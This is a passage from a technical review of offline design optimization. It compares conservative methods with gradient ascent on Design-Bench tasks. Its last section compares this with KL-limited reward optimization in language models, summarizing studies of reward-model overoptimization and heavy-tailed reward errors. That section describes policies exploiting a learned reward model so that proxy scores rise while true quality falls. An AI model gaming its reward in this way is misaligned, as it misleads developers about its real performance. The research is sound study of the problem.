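The test also cannot help when no record resembles the new designs. In the two-objective example, the records stop at 0.1 and the designs lie at 1 or beyond, so the ratio at those designs has a zero in its denominator. The calculation may still return an answer. Every held-out record would have a weight of zero, so the correction would vanish, and a version of the test based on large-sample approximations would accept the surrogate's predictions without correction. Checking that the weights average about 1, as they should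 in a large sample that covers the designs, guards against this.

Fannjiang and Park tested the method in simulated protein and RNA design tasks. In the protein experiments, it used 5,000 labeled sequences to train the surrogate and 5,000 for the test. With known density ratios, its error rate always stayed below the limit, even in the faster approximate version. It also returned settings reasonably often from menus of a few hundred. With estimated ratios, they report that it still selected successful settings more effectively than alternatives such as relying on the predictions alone.

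They also tried a version based on conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out records to put a range around each prediction that has a chosen probability of containing the true value. This version has a similar guarantee, but it never selected anything in their experiments, so a selector can be too conservative, just as a search can.

The guarantee for the main method applies to all the designs that a setting produces, taken as a group. It doesn't cover the further selection an engineer makes by generating thousands of designs and building the one with the highest prediction.

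### Selecting policies from logged decisions

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning face the same choice when they have trained several policies with different amounts of pessimism and can't test any of them. Using the recorded data to choose among them is called off-policy selection.

For one-step decisions, the log can sometimes provide an unbiased estimate of a new policy's performance. Suppose a website showed each visitor one of ten articles at random. To estimate how a new rule would have done, the analyst averages the results from the visits where the website happened to show the article the rule would have chosen, about one in ten. More generally, the analyst weights each result by the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's, which is another density ratio. Wang and colleagues used a selection step of this kind to tune the pessimism in their method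 for contextual bandits.

The weights multiply when a policy makes several decisions in a row. If the old policy chose between two actions at random ten times, only one sequence in 1,024 matches a given new policy throughout, so a log of 10,000 sequences contains about ten useful ones. Fitting a model of the policy's value uses the data more efficiently, but it brings back extrapolation error.

An engineer with a fixed set of designs usually has no recorded probabilities from which to compute the weights, and a design that no one has built has no matching record. Off-policy selection can work for design only when the engineer knows how the records were generated and the new designs overlap with them. Fannjiang and Park's test requires the same conditions.

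### One default for every task

The simplest approach is to fix the settings in advance, as many methods do. COMs, for example, use one threshold for all continuous tasks and another for all discrete ones. Default settings need no extra records or density ratios, but using them assumes that the new problem resembles those on which they worked.

In the one-dimensional example, the assumption is about how sharply the objective curves. Suppose the objective is x − cx²/2, where c is the curvature, and the default is λ = 1. The search then goes to x = 1 and captures a fraction 2c − c² of the possible improvement. This is at least 75% for any c between 0.5 and 1.5. At c = 1/4 it is 44%, at c = 2 it is zero, and at higher curvatures the design is worse than the starting point. A default therefore works fairly well as long as the curvature is not much higher than the value it was chosen for. An engineer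 who is unsure of the curvature should choose a default for the highest value that seems plausible.

Normalization helps a default setting carry over to other tasks, as with the COMs threshold. When Trabucco and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent on Hopper without normalization, the result was 1.4 times worse. But normalization uses only the spread of the records. In the two-objective example, standardizing the records would rescale both objectives almost identically and leave the choice between them open.

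Another source of assumptions is experience with similar problems. Researchers have trained models to pick an optimization algorithm from the features of a problem, but *Agentic Optimization* (2026) points out that this requires many runs on problems of the same family, which is impractical when each evaluation is expensive. In that paper, an AI agent built on a large language model instead uses its general knowledge. It reads a description of an engineering problem and chooses the algorithm, the evaluation budget and other settings before any evaluation. Such an agent could also suggest a plausible limit on curvature for an offline search, but the records could not show whether the limit was right.

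### Spending a few real measurements

A few tests can provide information about the curvature that no selector based on the records can. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the engineer knows the slope at zero, one measurement at a distance x gives an estimate of the curvature c with a standard error of 2σ/x². With σ = 0.1, that is 20 at x = 0.1, 0.2 at x = 1 and 0.05 at x = 2. A sensible procedure is to test the design from a cautious setting and use the result to decide whether to loosen that setting. A test at x = 1 that returned about 0.875 would justify moving to x = 2, but one that returned about 0.5 would not.

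When only one round of testing is possible, the engineer can spread the batch over several settings. Suppose four settings look equally plausible, but only one works, and each design from that setting has a 2% chance of being excellent. Putting all 128 designs into one setting chosen at random finds an excellent design 23% of the time, while putting 32 into each setting finds one 48% of the time. If the engineer already knew the right setting, the full batch would succeed 92% of the time, so a reliable way to select the setting would still be valuable.

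Testing a random sample of designs can miss the errors that mislead a search. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, study searches in which a surrogate picks the best of N candidates. Suppose the surrogate greatly overestimates one candidate in 1,000. A check of 50 random candidates will miss these errors 95% of the time. But a pool of 1,000 will contain at least one overestimated candidate 63% of the time, and the surrogate is then likely to rank one of them first.

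They therefore recommend repeatedly drawing a pool, letting the surrogate choose one candidate, and measuring only that one. If 59 chosen candidates in a row turn out well, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most 5% of future choices will be bad. To get the same guarantee by testing random candidates, the engineer would have to show that the surrogate overestimates fewer than one in 20,000, which takes about 60,000 tests without a failure.

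This audit shows whether the chosen designs are bad, but not whether the surrogate missed better ones. Ma and Zhao prove that, in the worst case, any audit needs a number of measurements proportional to the size of the pool to certify that no better designs were missed. Conservatism probably has the same asymmetry, since a setting that is too loose soon produces disappointing designs, while one that is too strict produces acceptable designs without any sign that better ones exist.

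They tested their theory on tasks with known true scores for every candidate, including 1,728 configurations of a machine-learning model and 15,625 neural network architectures. Across 432 trained surrogates, the results of a 120-round audit had a rank correlation between 0.80 and 0.94 with the surrogates' performance in a search. For R², the usual measure of predictive accuracy, the correlation was as low as 0.33. Each round compares the surrogate's choice with a fresh random candidate, which takes two measurements, so the full audit takes 240.

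That is practical when each measurement requires training a small network, but not when it requires building an aircraft. An audit also applies to only one surrogate and one source of candidates. Changing α means retraining the surrogate and auditing it again, so auditing ten values would take 2,400 measurements. Using the audit only to check a single setting that the engineer has chosen on other grounds takes far fewer.

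Ma and Zhao also insist that a surrogate's predictions must never count as measurements when deciding whether to trust it. They construct a case with two candidates in which a procedure that breaks this rule always certifies the wrong one without running any real test. Choosing λ by the predicted value of the final design is a similar mistake. Using a validation model trained on the same records as the surrogate is a milder one, because the two models may share errors.

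In one practical example, an automated laboratory reported dozens of new materials, guided by a model's rankings of millions of candidate crystals. Independent researchers later re-examined the laboratory's top results and concluded that most of the claimed successes were misidentified or already known. The model's average accuracy could not have revealed this.

Measurements help most when the search can learn from them. In one WingBench task, with 32 simulator queries per run, a version of CMA-ES that used simulator results only for selection delivered a recommended wing in none of ten runs. A version guided by feedback did so in six of ten runs, and another evolutionary method with feedback did so in all ten. WingBench concludes that the offline models it tested "do not remove the need for online learning". With only ten runs each, the success rates are imprecise, but the difference between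 none and ten is too large to be chance.

Kim and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using the measurement budget on designs that are promising or uncertain, then making the final choice with a cautious offline search. The engineer still has to choose a penalty strength for that search, but the records now include some designs from the region it will explore.

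## How well-tuned simple baselines compare with conservative methods

In Design-Bench, Trabucco and colleagues found plain gradient ascent competitive with much more complex methods on four of the eight tasks, and the evolutionary method CMA-ES competitive on four as well. This is surprising because neither baseline penalizes unfamiliar designs. The complex methods train generative models of the recorded designs, and the results suggested that several tasks may not need such models.

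Earlier papers had reported poor results for ascent. Trabucco and colleagues got better results mainly by changing how they prepared the data and set the step size.

### What "well-tuned" meant

The recipe uses the same search settings on every task. The surrogate trains on normalized scores until its validation loss stops falling. The search starts from the 128 best records and takes 200 steps. Its learning rate is multiplied by √d for d design variables, so that each variable moves about as far in large problems as in small ones. Two variants train five networks instead of one and maximize either the mean or the minimum of their predictions.

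Normalizing the designs as well as the scores changes where the search goes. Let σ_j be the standard deviation of variable j among the records and σ_y that of the scores. A step of size η in the normalized space moves the original variable by

η (σ_j²/σ_y) ∂f̂/∂x_j.

Suppose that raising either of two variables by one standard deviation raises the score by one unit, but the first has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the second of 10. The slopes are then 10 and 0.1. Without normalization, a step moves the first variable by 100η standard deviations and the second by 0.01η, so the search leaves the data along the first variable when it has barely moved along the second. With normalization, both variables move the same number of standard deviations. The "unrestrained" baseline is therefore already somewhat restrained, because it takes a fixed number of steps and the spread of the records sets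 their length.

The 1.4-fold loss on Hopper without normalization is uncertain. Single-network ascent averaged 1.035 with a standard deviation of 0.482 over eight runs. If the unnormalized runs varied as much, the gap is only a little more than one standard error. The argument from the formula is stronger than this measurement. For discrete designs such as DNA, the main text of Design-Bench describes normalizing only the scores, but the appendix describes normalizing the log-probabilities too, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the released code.

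The ensemble takes about five times as much compute to train as one network. COMs take more than that, because every training update includes a 50-step search for designs to penalize.

### COMs against ascent, task by task

In the COMs paper, Trabucco and colleagues score each method by the best of 128 designs. Over seven tasks, COMs averages 0.985, and the runner-up, ascent on the mean of five networks, averages 0.852. The lead comes entirely from two tasks, Ant, where COMs is ahead by 0.50, and Hopper, where it is ahead by 0.47. On the other five, ascent averages 0.787 and COMs 0.779.

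Two of those five are the fluorescent protein task and UTR, which Design-Bench dropped because they did not distinguish the methods. On the protein task, eight of the ten methods scored 0.864 or 0.865. The COMs paper also counts how often each method comes within one standard deviation of the best score. COMs did so on four of the seven tasks, as did MINs, a generative method with a much lower average.

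The next table uses the eight tasks that Design-Bench kept. The last column is the gap divided by its standard error, so values between −2 and 2 could easily be due to chance.

| Task | Best visible record | Ascent, mean of five | COMs | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.986 | 0.973 | −0.013 | −1.8 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.467 | 0.645 | 0.730 | +0.085 | +1.8 |
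| ChEMBL | 0.605 | 0.652 | 0.633 | −0.019 | −10.7 |
| NAS | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.459 | +0.026 | +0.5 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.499 | 0.439 | −0.060 | −4.6 |
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.445 | 0.944 | +0.499 | +17.3 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.892 | 0.949 | +0.057 | +8.7 |
| Hopper | 1.000 | 1.586 | 2.056 | +0.470 | +2.4 |

COMs clearly beat gradient ascent on the two robot-body tasks but clearly lose to it on Superconductor. COMs also lead on Hopper, though less decisively, and that task's recorded scores don't match its simulator. The gap on ChEMBL looks decisive only because both methods' scores hardly varied between runs.

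On Ant, the ensemble's best design is worse than the best record it started from, so taking no ascent steps would have scored higher than taking 200. At least 0.12 of the 0.50 gap to COMs therefore comes from ascent making its starting designs worse. An engineer could avoid this loss by replacing one proposal in the batch with the best record. This would raise the ensemble's score on Ant from 0.445 to at least 0.565 and would rarely lower its score on other tasks. COMs would still be far ahead, at 0.944.

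### Errors in the published scores

Design-Bench also lists the scores in their original units, and these are inconsistent with the normalized scores in several places. The normalized scores for MINs on Superconductor, Ant and D'Kitty are identical to those for the mean ensemble, down to the standard deviations, but the two methods are far apart in the original units. On Ant, for example, MINs scored 505.5 and the ensemble 48.1. Converting the MINs scores with the scale implied by the other methods' entries gives about 0.47, 0.91 and 0.95 instead of the printed 0.499, 0.445 and 0.892. The COMs paper's average of 0.745 for MINs also fits the converted figures, while the printed ones would give 0.675. MINs, a generative method, therefore appears from the printed row to have failed on Ant, although it almost matched COMs there.

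The COMs entries for the two DNA tasks have a similar problem. Converting COMs' original TF Bind 10 score gives about 0.63, which would put COMs slightly behind the ensemble instead of 0.085 ahead. On TF Bind 8, the original scores and the COMs paper both give COMs 0.945 instead of 0.973, which widens ascent's lead to more than three standard errors. The normalized figures probably come from a different set of runs.

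On ChEMBL, single-network ascent and the lowest-of-five ensemble have nearly equal scores in the original units (32,515 and 32,617), but their normalized scores are 0.307 and 0.653. No single conversion can produce both normalized scores, so the ChEMBL gap in the table means very little.

### The typical design in the batch

The median score of the 128 designs matters more than the best score to an engineer who can build only a few of them. Averaged over the seven tasks in the COMs paper, the median is 0.590 for COMs, 0.574 for MINs and 0.528 for the mean ensemble. COMs' lead over ascent is about half as large as it is for the best design, and it comes from the same tasks.

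| Task | Best visible record | Ascent, mean of five | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.616 | 0.497 |
| UTR | 0.593 | 0.601 | 0.608 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.469 | 0.386 |
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.187 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.748 | 0.885 |
| Hopper | 1.000 | 0.243 | 0.375 |

On the robot tasks, ascent makes the typical design much worse, while COMs roughly preserve its quality on the two robot bodies. On TF Bind 8 and Superconductor, ascent improves the typical design, and COMs improve it less or not at all. The median COMs design clearly beats the best record only on TF Bind 8, and beats it slightly on UTR. MINs had the best median on both robot-body tasks, 0.618 on Ant and 0.887 on D'Kitty, so forms of conservatism other than a penalty on the surrogate can also protect a batch of designs.

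CMA-ES shows how much the choice of percentile can matter. On Ant, the best of its 128 designs averaged 1.214, higher than for any other method, with a standard deviation of 0.732. Its median design scored −0.045, worse than every design in the full dataset. CMA-ES is therefore a strong baseline on Ant for someone who can test all 128 robots and accept that at least half may do badly. On the fluorescent protein, its best design scored 0.054, against 0.789 for the best record in the training data.

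The COMs paper also varies how many designs the oracle may score. On Hopper, the score for COMs hardly changed when the batch shrank from 128 designs to 55. Single-network ascent needed about twice as many designs as COMs to reach its best score, which was lower than that of COMs.

### The ranking in September 2026

These comparisons are now several years old. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* ranks 25 methods on the five tasks that most later work uses, which exclude Hopper. Its own method, uncertainty-aware gradient-guided trajectory learning (UGTL), has the best average rank, 3.1. UGTL trains a diffusion model on its improving paths and generates designs by continuing a recorded path toward a score above the best on record. Learning to rank (LTR), which trains the surrogate to order designs instead of predicting their scores, is second at 4.8, and bidirectional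 learning (BDI) is third at 5.9. COMs rank 10.3 on average, the three versions of ascent between 11.6 and 12.0, and CMA-ES 12.2.

The ranking includes 19 methods designed specifically for offline problems, and 11 of them have a worse average rank than single-network ascent. These 11 include BONET, which trains a Transformer on sorted sequences of records (average rank 16.5), the policy-guided search that learns its step sizes (14.6), and the source-critic method of Yao and colleagues (21.1).

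The overall average hides a sharp split between kinds of task. The table below computes the average ranks separately from the same scores.

| Method | TF Bind 8, TF Bind 10, Superconductor | Ant, D'Kitty | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGTL | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| LTR | 4.7 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| BDI | 5.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| COMs | 12.0 | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| Ascent, lowest of five | 6.3 | 19.5 | 11.6 |
| Ascent, mean of five | 6.7 | 19.5 | 11.8 |
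| Ascent, one network | 6.0 | 21.0 | 12.0 |
| CMA-ES | 12.3 | 12.0 | 12.2 |

On the first three tasks, only UGTL, LTR and BDI have a better average rank than single-network ascent. On the two robot tasks, ascent is close to the bottom. Nine of the 19 specialized methods, including COMs, MINs and BONET, beat it on both robot tasks and lost to it on all three of the others. Some of those losses are tiny. For example, COMs scored 0.644 on TF Bind 10 against 0.646 for ascent. Still, this pattern would be expected if many of these methods mostly move along a tradeoff between caution and boldness, gaining on tasks where caution helps and losing on the others. The top three seem to have improved the tradeoff itself, since each lost to single-network ascent on only one task, and by at most 0.013.

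Average scores give a different order from average ranks. CMA-ES has the highest average score of all 25 methods, 0.897 against 0.816 for UGTL, but only because it scores 1.712 on Ant. Without Ant, COMs and the mean ensemble both average about 0.75, and UGTL averages about 0.03 more.

### Margins and deviations

Many of the differences in these rankings are small compared with the variation between runs. On TF Bind 10, the methods in third to eleventh place have average scores between 0.662 and 0.641. This 0.021 range is smaller than the standard deviation between runs for six of the nine methods. Chance could therefore move a method several places on this task, which would change its average rank over five tasks by a fifth as much.

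UGTL's lead over LTR is also uneven. UGTL is ahead by nearly four standard errors on Ant, LTR is ahead by about as much on TF Bind 8, and the other three gaps are less than two standard errors, so a reader could reasonably prefer either method. The gaps on Ant between ascent and most other methods are much larger. They are about 0.6, while the standard deviations are mostly below 0.05, so noise could not plausibly explain them.

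### Baselines that change between papers

Repeated comparisons should show whether a baseline's score is stable. The 2026 ranking takes the scores of 20 of its 24 competing methods from the paper that introduced LTR and runs the other four with their official code. Most of its scores for gradient ascent, COMs and CMA-ES are close to those in Design-Bench, but its scores for the ensembles on Ant are not.

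| Method on Ant | Design-Bench, 2022 | Ranking of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascent, one network | 0.293 | 0.273 |
| Ascent, mean of five | 0.445 | 0.306 |
| Ascent, lowest of five | 0.479 | 0.282 |
| COMs | 0.944 | 0.916 |
| CMA-ES | 1.214 | 1.712 |

The mean ensemble's score fell by about four standard errors and the lowest-of-five ensemble's by nearly eight. These drops are too large to be chance, so something in the code, data or settings must differ. An ensemble greatly improves ascent on Ant in the 2022 scores but hardly helps in the later ones. The CMA-ES score changed by more, 0.5, but this is only 1.3 standard errors because its scores vary so much from run to run.

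Trabucco and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2022, when their scores for existing methods differed from those in the original papers. They attributed the difference to the standard procedure they had used to prepare the datasets. If so, a method's advantage can depend on which subset of the records it receives. Copying scores from one paper to the next saves compute but carries forward any mistake, such as the published one in the MINs row.

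### Unequal tuning

The simple baselines have generally had less tuning than the methods that beat them. In Design-Bench, gradient ascent takes 200 steps and COMs take 50, so any advantage COMs show could come from the conservative training, the shorter search, or both.

A fair test would choose the number of steps, α, τ and every other setting on some tasks, then use the same values on the others.

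UGTL's settings show why tuning matters for the top of the ranking. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* varies several of them one at a time and scores the results with the oracle. For four settings, the value used in the main experiments had a better average than both alternatives on all five tasks. If the main configuration and the eight alternatives were equally good, the main one would come first on every task only about once in 59,000 tries, so its values must be better on these tasks. Three of the four values came from an earlier trajectory method tested on the same benchmark, so oracle scores may have influenced them at some stage, even if nobody ran a deliberate search. The paper's argument that shared values make extensive tuning for each task unnecessary is fair, but an engineer with a new problem does not know whether those values would still be best.

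Part of the UGTL result also comes from how it selects the final batch, not from the surrogate or the search. UGTL groups its 2,048 best candidates into 128 clusters and submits the top design from each, rather than the 128 designs with the highest predictions. This raised the average score on all five tasks. Ascent could use the same step, which needs only a larger pool of candidates. Spreading the batch across clusters protects against filling all 128 places with designs that share the same overestimate.

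### What the oracle can hide

Ascent has its largest lead over COMs on Superconductor, where the oracle is a random forest. A random forest predicts by averaging recorded scores, so its prediction stops changing once a design lies beyond the outermost records in every feature the forest uses. For example, a forest that learned the one-dimensional objective x − x²/2 from records between 0 and 1 would predict about 0.5 at x = 4, the value at the edge of its data, although the true value is −4. A search that goes too far in a promising direction therefore keeps most of its score under this kind of oracle, while a laboratory or simulator would record a failure.

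This error favors less conservative methods, and it could account for some of gradient ascent's lead on Superconductor. The robot tasks use simulators, which do penalize a design that goes too far, and gradient ascent does badly on those tasks.

Ascent also leads on TF Bind 8, where the oracle is a table of real measurements, so oracle error cannot be the only reason it does well. Less conservative methods have an advantage on this task because no design can lie far from the data.

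The other learned oracles have lower rank correlations with held-out data than the one for Superconductor. The transformers that score the protein and UTR tasks reach 0.85 and 0.64, respectively. For ChEMBL, Trabucco and colleagues chose their assay (a laboratory test of the molecules) because a random forest fitted it well, whereas most assays in the database gave a correlation below 0.5. That was a sensible way to get a usable oracle, but a typical assay would be much harder to predict than the benchmark suggests.

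### Small datasets

All five tasks in the 2026 ranking have at least 10,000 training records, and many laboratories have far fewer. In *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained surrogates of a standard four-variable test function on fractions of 8,000 samples. They then compared the surrogates' gradients with the true ones at 2,000 test points. The gradient error rose substantially as the training data shrank. Since ascent follows the gradient, this suggests that it would perform worse on small datasets than comparisons on large ones show.

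The OptBias method ends with a plain gradient search from good records, with no penalty, but it trains its surrogate differently. It fits a Gaussian process to the records, then slightly varies the process's settings to create many synthetic objectives that agree with the data. It follows each objective uphill and downhill from the records. A network learns the gradients that these objectives share, then trains on the real records. Fadhel and colleagues report that OptBias consistently produced better designs than existing methods when data were scarce.

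The synthetic objectives bring in restraint of their own. In the one-dimensional example, suppose that the records establish only that the objective is 0 at x = 0 and has a slope of 1 there. A Gaussian process with an average of zero and the common squared-exponential kernel then predicts

x · exp(−x²/(2ℓ²)),

where ℓ, the length scale, is the distance over which the process expects nearby designs to have similar values. This curve peaks at x = ℓ and then falls back toward zero. A search on it stops at a distance of ℓ, just as a search with penalty strength λ stops at 1/λ. The best length scale is therefore 1, and a larger one takes the search too far.

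The method replaces the choice of a penalty with an assumption about smoothness. Records close to zero carry little information about ℓ, because the curve looks almost straight there for any large ℓ. Fadhel and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the true objective is smooth, at least around its best designs. D'Kitty would be a hard test of this assumption because its score drops suddenly.

### Where restraint pays

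The case for conservatism is strongest on Ant and D'Kitty. The best COMs design beat the best from every version of ascent on both tasks, in the 2022 scores and in the 2026 ranking. The median COMs design was also better in the 2022 scores. Simulators score the designs on both tasks, so errors in a learned oracle cannot explain the gaps.

How the researchers collected the records helps explain why. They made small random changes to the standard robot body, ran CMA-ES on the simulator from there, and restarted until they had 25,000 designs. The records therefore cluster around one working body and the improvements found near it. A 60-dimensional body can fail in many ways, and the dataset contains few examples of most of them. Ascent changes all 60 dimensions at once and moves into designs the dataset barely covers, while methods that stay near the records keep most of what made the original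 robot walk.

Almost any kind of restraint gets most of the benefit. In the 2026 ranking, 16 methods other than CMA-ES scored above 0.8 on Ant, including generative models, methods that train on improving paths, and Bayesian optimization on a Gaussian process, while ascent stayed near 0.3. COMs scored 0.916, in the middle of that group. These results support restraint on such problems, but they do not show that the penalty in COMs is the best way to apply it.

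An engineer can judge which of the two situations is closer before the search begins, from the number of variables, the share of possible designs on record and how the data were collected. The results favor a normalized ensemble and a bold search when designs have eight DNA letters and half the sequences have been measured, but they favor staying close to the recorded designs when dozens of dimensions interact and the records are gathered around one working design. Superconductor, with 86 variables, would contradict this rule if its oracle were reliable.

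## Comparison with KL-limited reward optimization in language models

Developers of language models also have to decide how far to trust a learned score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which response people would prefer. The reward model scores each response, and further training raises the average score of the language model's responses. The language model is a policy, here a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

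The reward model is a surrogate, and it is least reliable for responses unlike the ones people compared. Developers therefore limit how far the policy π moves from the initial policy π₀, usually with the KL divergence:

KL = average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses y that π produces.

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If a policy always gives one response that π₀ gives 1% of the time, its KL divergence from π₀ is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. The parts of the two problems correspond as follows.

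| Design from a fixed dataset | Reward optimization |
|---|---|
| Objective | True reward, such as people's judgments |
| Surrogate | Reward model |
| Design | Policy |
| Dataset | Initial policy, which usually wrote the responses that people compared |
| Distance from the data | KL divergence, or its square root |
| Penalty strength λ | KL coefficient |
| Number of search steps | Training steps, or the number of responses to choose from |

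With a penalty, training maximizes the average score minus λ times the KL divergence. The best policy multiplies each response's initial probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the scores under π₀ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this raises the average score by σ²/λ and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2λ²) nats. The square root of the KL divergence, d, is then proportional to 1/λ, as the distance was in the one-dimensional design example.

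### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring the true reward at many KL distances would take a huge number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses from the policy, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the rest, optimized against those, and scored the results with the gold model.

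They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the initial policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The other method, reinforcement learning, changes the policy itself. For best-of-n, the KL divergence has an exact formula. The percentile u of the chosen response has density nu^(n−1), and the average of log u is −1/n, so

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

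This gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d = √KL, and the initial policy's gold score set to zero, these curves fitted well:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd);
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Each method has its own fitted α and β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, so the fit at the larger distances was a prediction made before they had the data. The second curve cannot be right very close to the start, because its slope is infinite there, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

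The second curve also describes methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used the share of responses that GPT-4 preferred in place of a gold score, and found that the second curve had half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

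### Where the curves peak

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero:

d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β).

This is the same form as the true value in the one-dimensional example, x − x²/2, which has α = 1 and β = 1/2 and peaks at x = 1. The gain is back to zero at twice the peak distance. (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the position of the peak.)

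For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd.

This curve returns to zero at e, or about 2.7, times the peak distance, so overshooting by a given factor does less harm here. But the peak's position is very sensitive to α/β. Raising that ratio from 2 to 3 moves the peak from about 7 nats to about 55.

Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so policies could be optimized further against them. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same data instead of one made no difference, while four times as much data helped substantially. Policy size mattered little. With the same proxy, policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one had less to gain.

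Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that surrogates with the same validation loss were equally robust to optimization, whatever combination of model size and data had produced that loss. In the design examples, by contrast, objectives with very different safe distances gave nearly the same validation error. In Gao and colleagues' experiments the true reward stayed the same and only the surrogate changed, so validation loss was at least useful for comparing surrogates, though it does not give the KL divergence at which the true reward peaks for any of them.

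### A KL penalty against early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalty strengths and found that the gold score depended only on the KL divergence reached. A penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, but the policy was no better than an unpenalized one stopped at the same divergence. They describe the effect as similar to early stopping. Penalizing and stopping early could give different results in the design examples with several variables, but in this experiment any difference was too small to measure.

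The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance but not the gold score, so the increase was entirely overestimate. A developer comparing the two controls by proxy score would wrongly prefer the penalty. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Even without a penalty, their training algorithm limits how much the policy can change at each update, which slows its movement away from the initial policy. They don't know why this indirect limit seems to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty.

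### How far a given amount of data allows

The 2022 curves had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which each response's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two limits apply to the gain over the initial policy. With a KL budget of K, it is at most σ√(2K). With M comparisons, the policy knows something about at most 2M responses, and the best of so many normal draws is only about σ√(2 log 2M) above average. Together,

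gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the probability that a response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. They also construct a policy that gets within a constant factor of this limit. They conclude that K should grow in proportion to log(pM).

Data therefore has steeply diminishing returns. With p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, a gain of 37% for 500 times as much data. But the formula is too loose to set a KL budget. For 300,000 comparisons, the upper limit levels off at 13.3 nats, while their construction levels off at about 6.7. These values correspond to best-of-n sampling with n = 1.6 million and n = 2,100.

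Their theory also does not predict a decline in true reward. In the construction, the reward model gives each response its average true reward given the data, so its predictions are right on average for any policy that uses only those data. Raising the KL budget too far then brings no further gain but does no harm. Evidence against a larger budget has to come from experiments, where reward models are less well calibrated.

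Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M fitted these peak scores with an R² of 0.992. A line in log M fitted almost as well (0.990), and a line in √M fitted much worse (0.803). Statistical tests could distinguish the √log M and log M fits for the larger proxies with noise-free labels, but not for the smallest proxy. The experiments measured the height of the peak, so they support the rule for K only indirectly. The researchers used no human labels and trained no policies with reinforcement learning.

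### When a small KL divergence is not safe

In design, a distance penalty fails when the score drops sharply just beyond the data. KL divergence has a different weakness. It averages over the policy's responses, so it increases little when a rare response becomes somewhat less rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can make a KL limit useless when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

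Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ for t ≥ 1. A new policy raises that chance to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before.

| t | Chance under the initial policy | Chance under the new policy | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 15 | 0.0003 |

The rise stays the same while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. With normally distributed scores of the same standard deviation, a rise of 15 would require a KL divergence of 150 nats. If the extreme scores come from the reward model's errors, the new policy's true reward is about the same as before.

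Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the average true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. This resembles the harmless case of the optimizer's curse, in which the errors are equally large for every option. If the true reward and the error are both normal, with variances v and w, a fraction v/(v + w) of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward, however weak the penalty.

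To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models. They scored 16,000 texts written by a language model and used a search algorithm to look for texts with extreme scores. The rewards looked light-tailed. A policy that gave the search's best text 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the initial policy and gained less than 0.03 in reward. However, the search could cover only a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed reward suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

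If the errors were light-tailed and independent, the gold scores in the experiments by Gao and colleagues should not have fallen. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on the true reward. In their example, the true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is zero except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it has standard deviation 2. The error averages zero at every level of true reward. But almost all responses with very high scores have a true reward between −1 and 1 and a large error, so their average true reward levels off at 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but most of these responses have a true reward near 1.) If only responses with a true reward between −1 and 0 had errors, the average would rise at first and then fall back to about 0.

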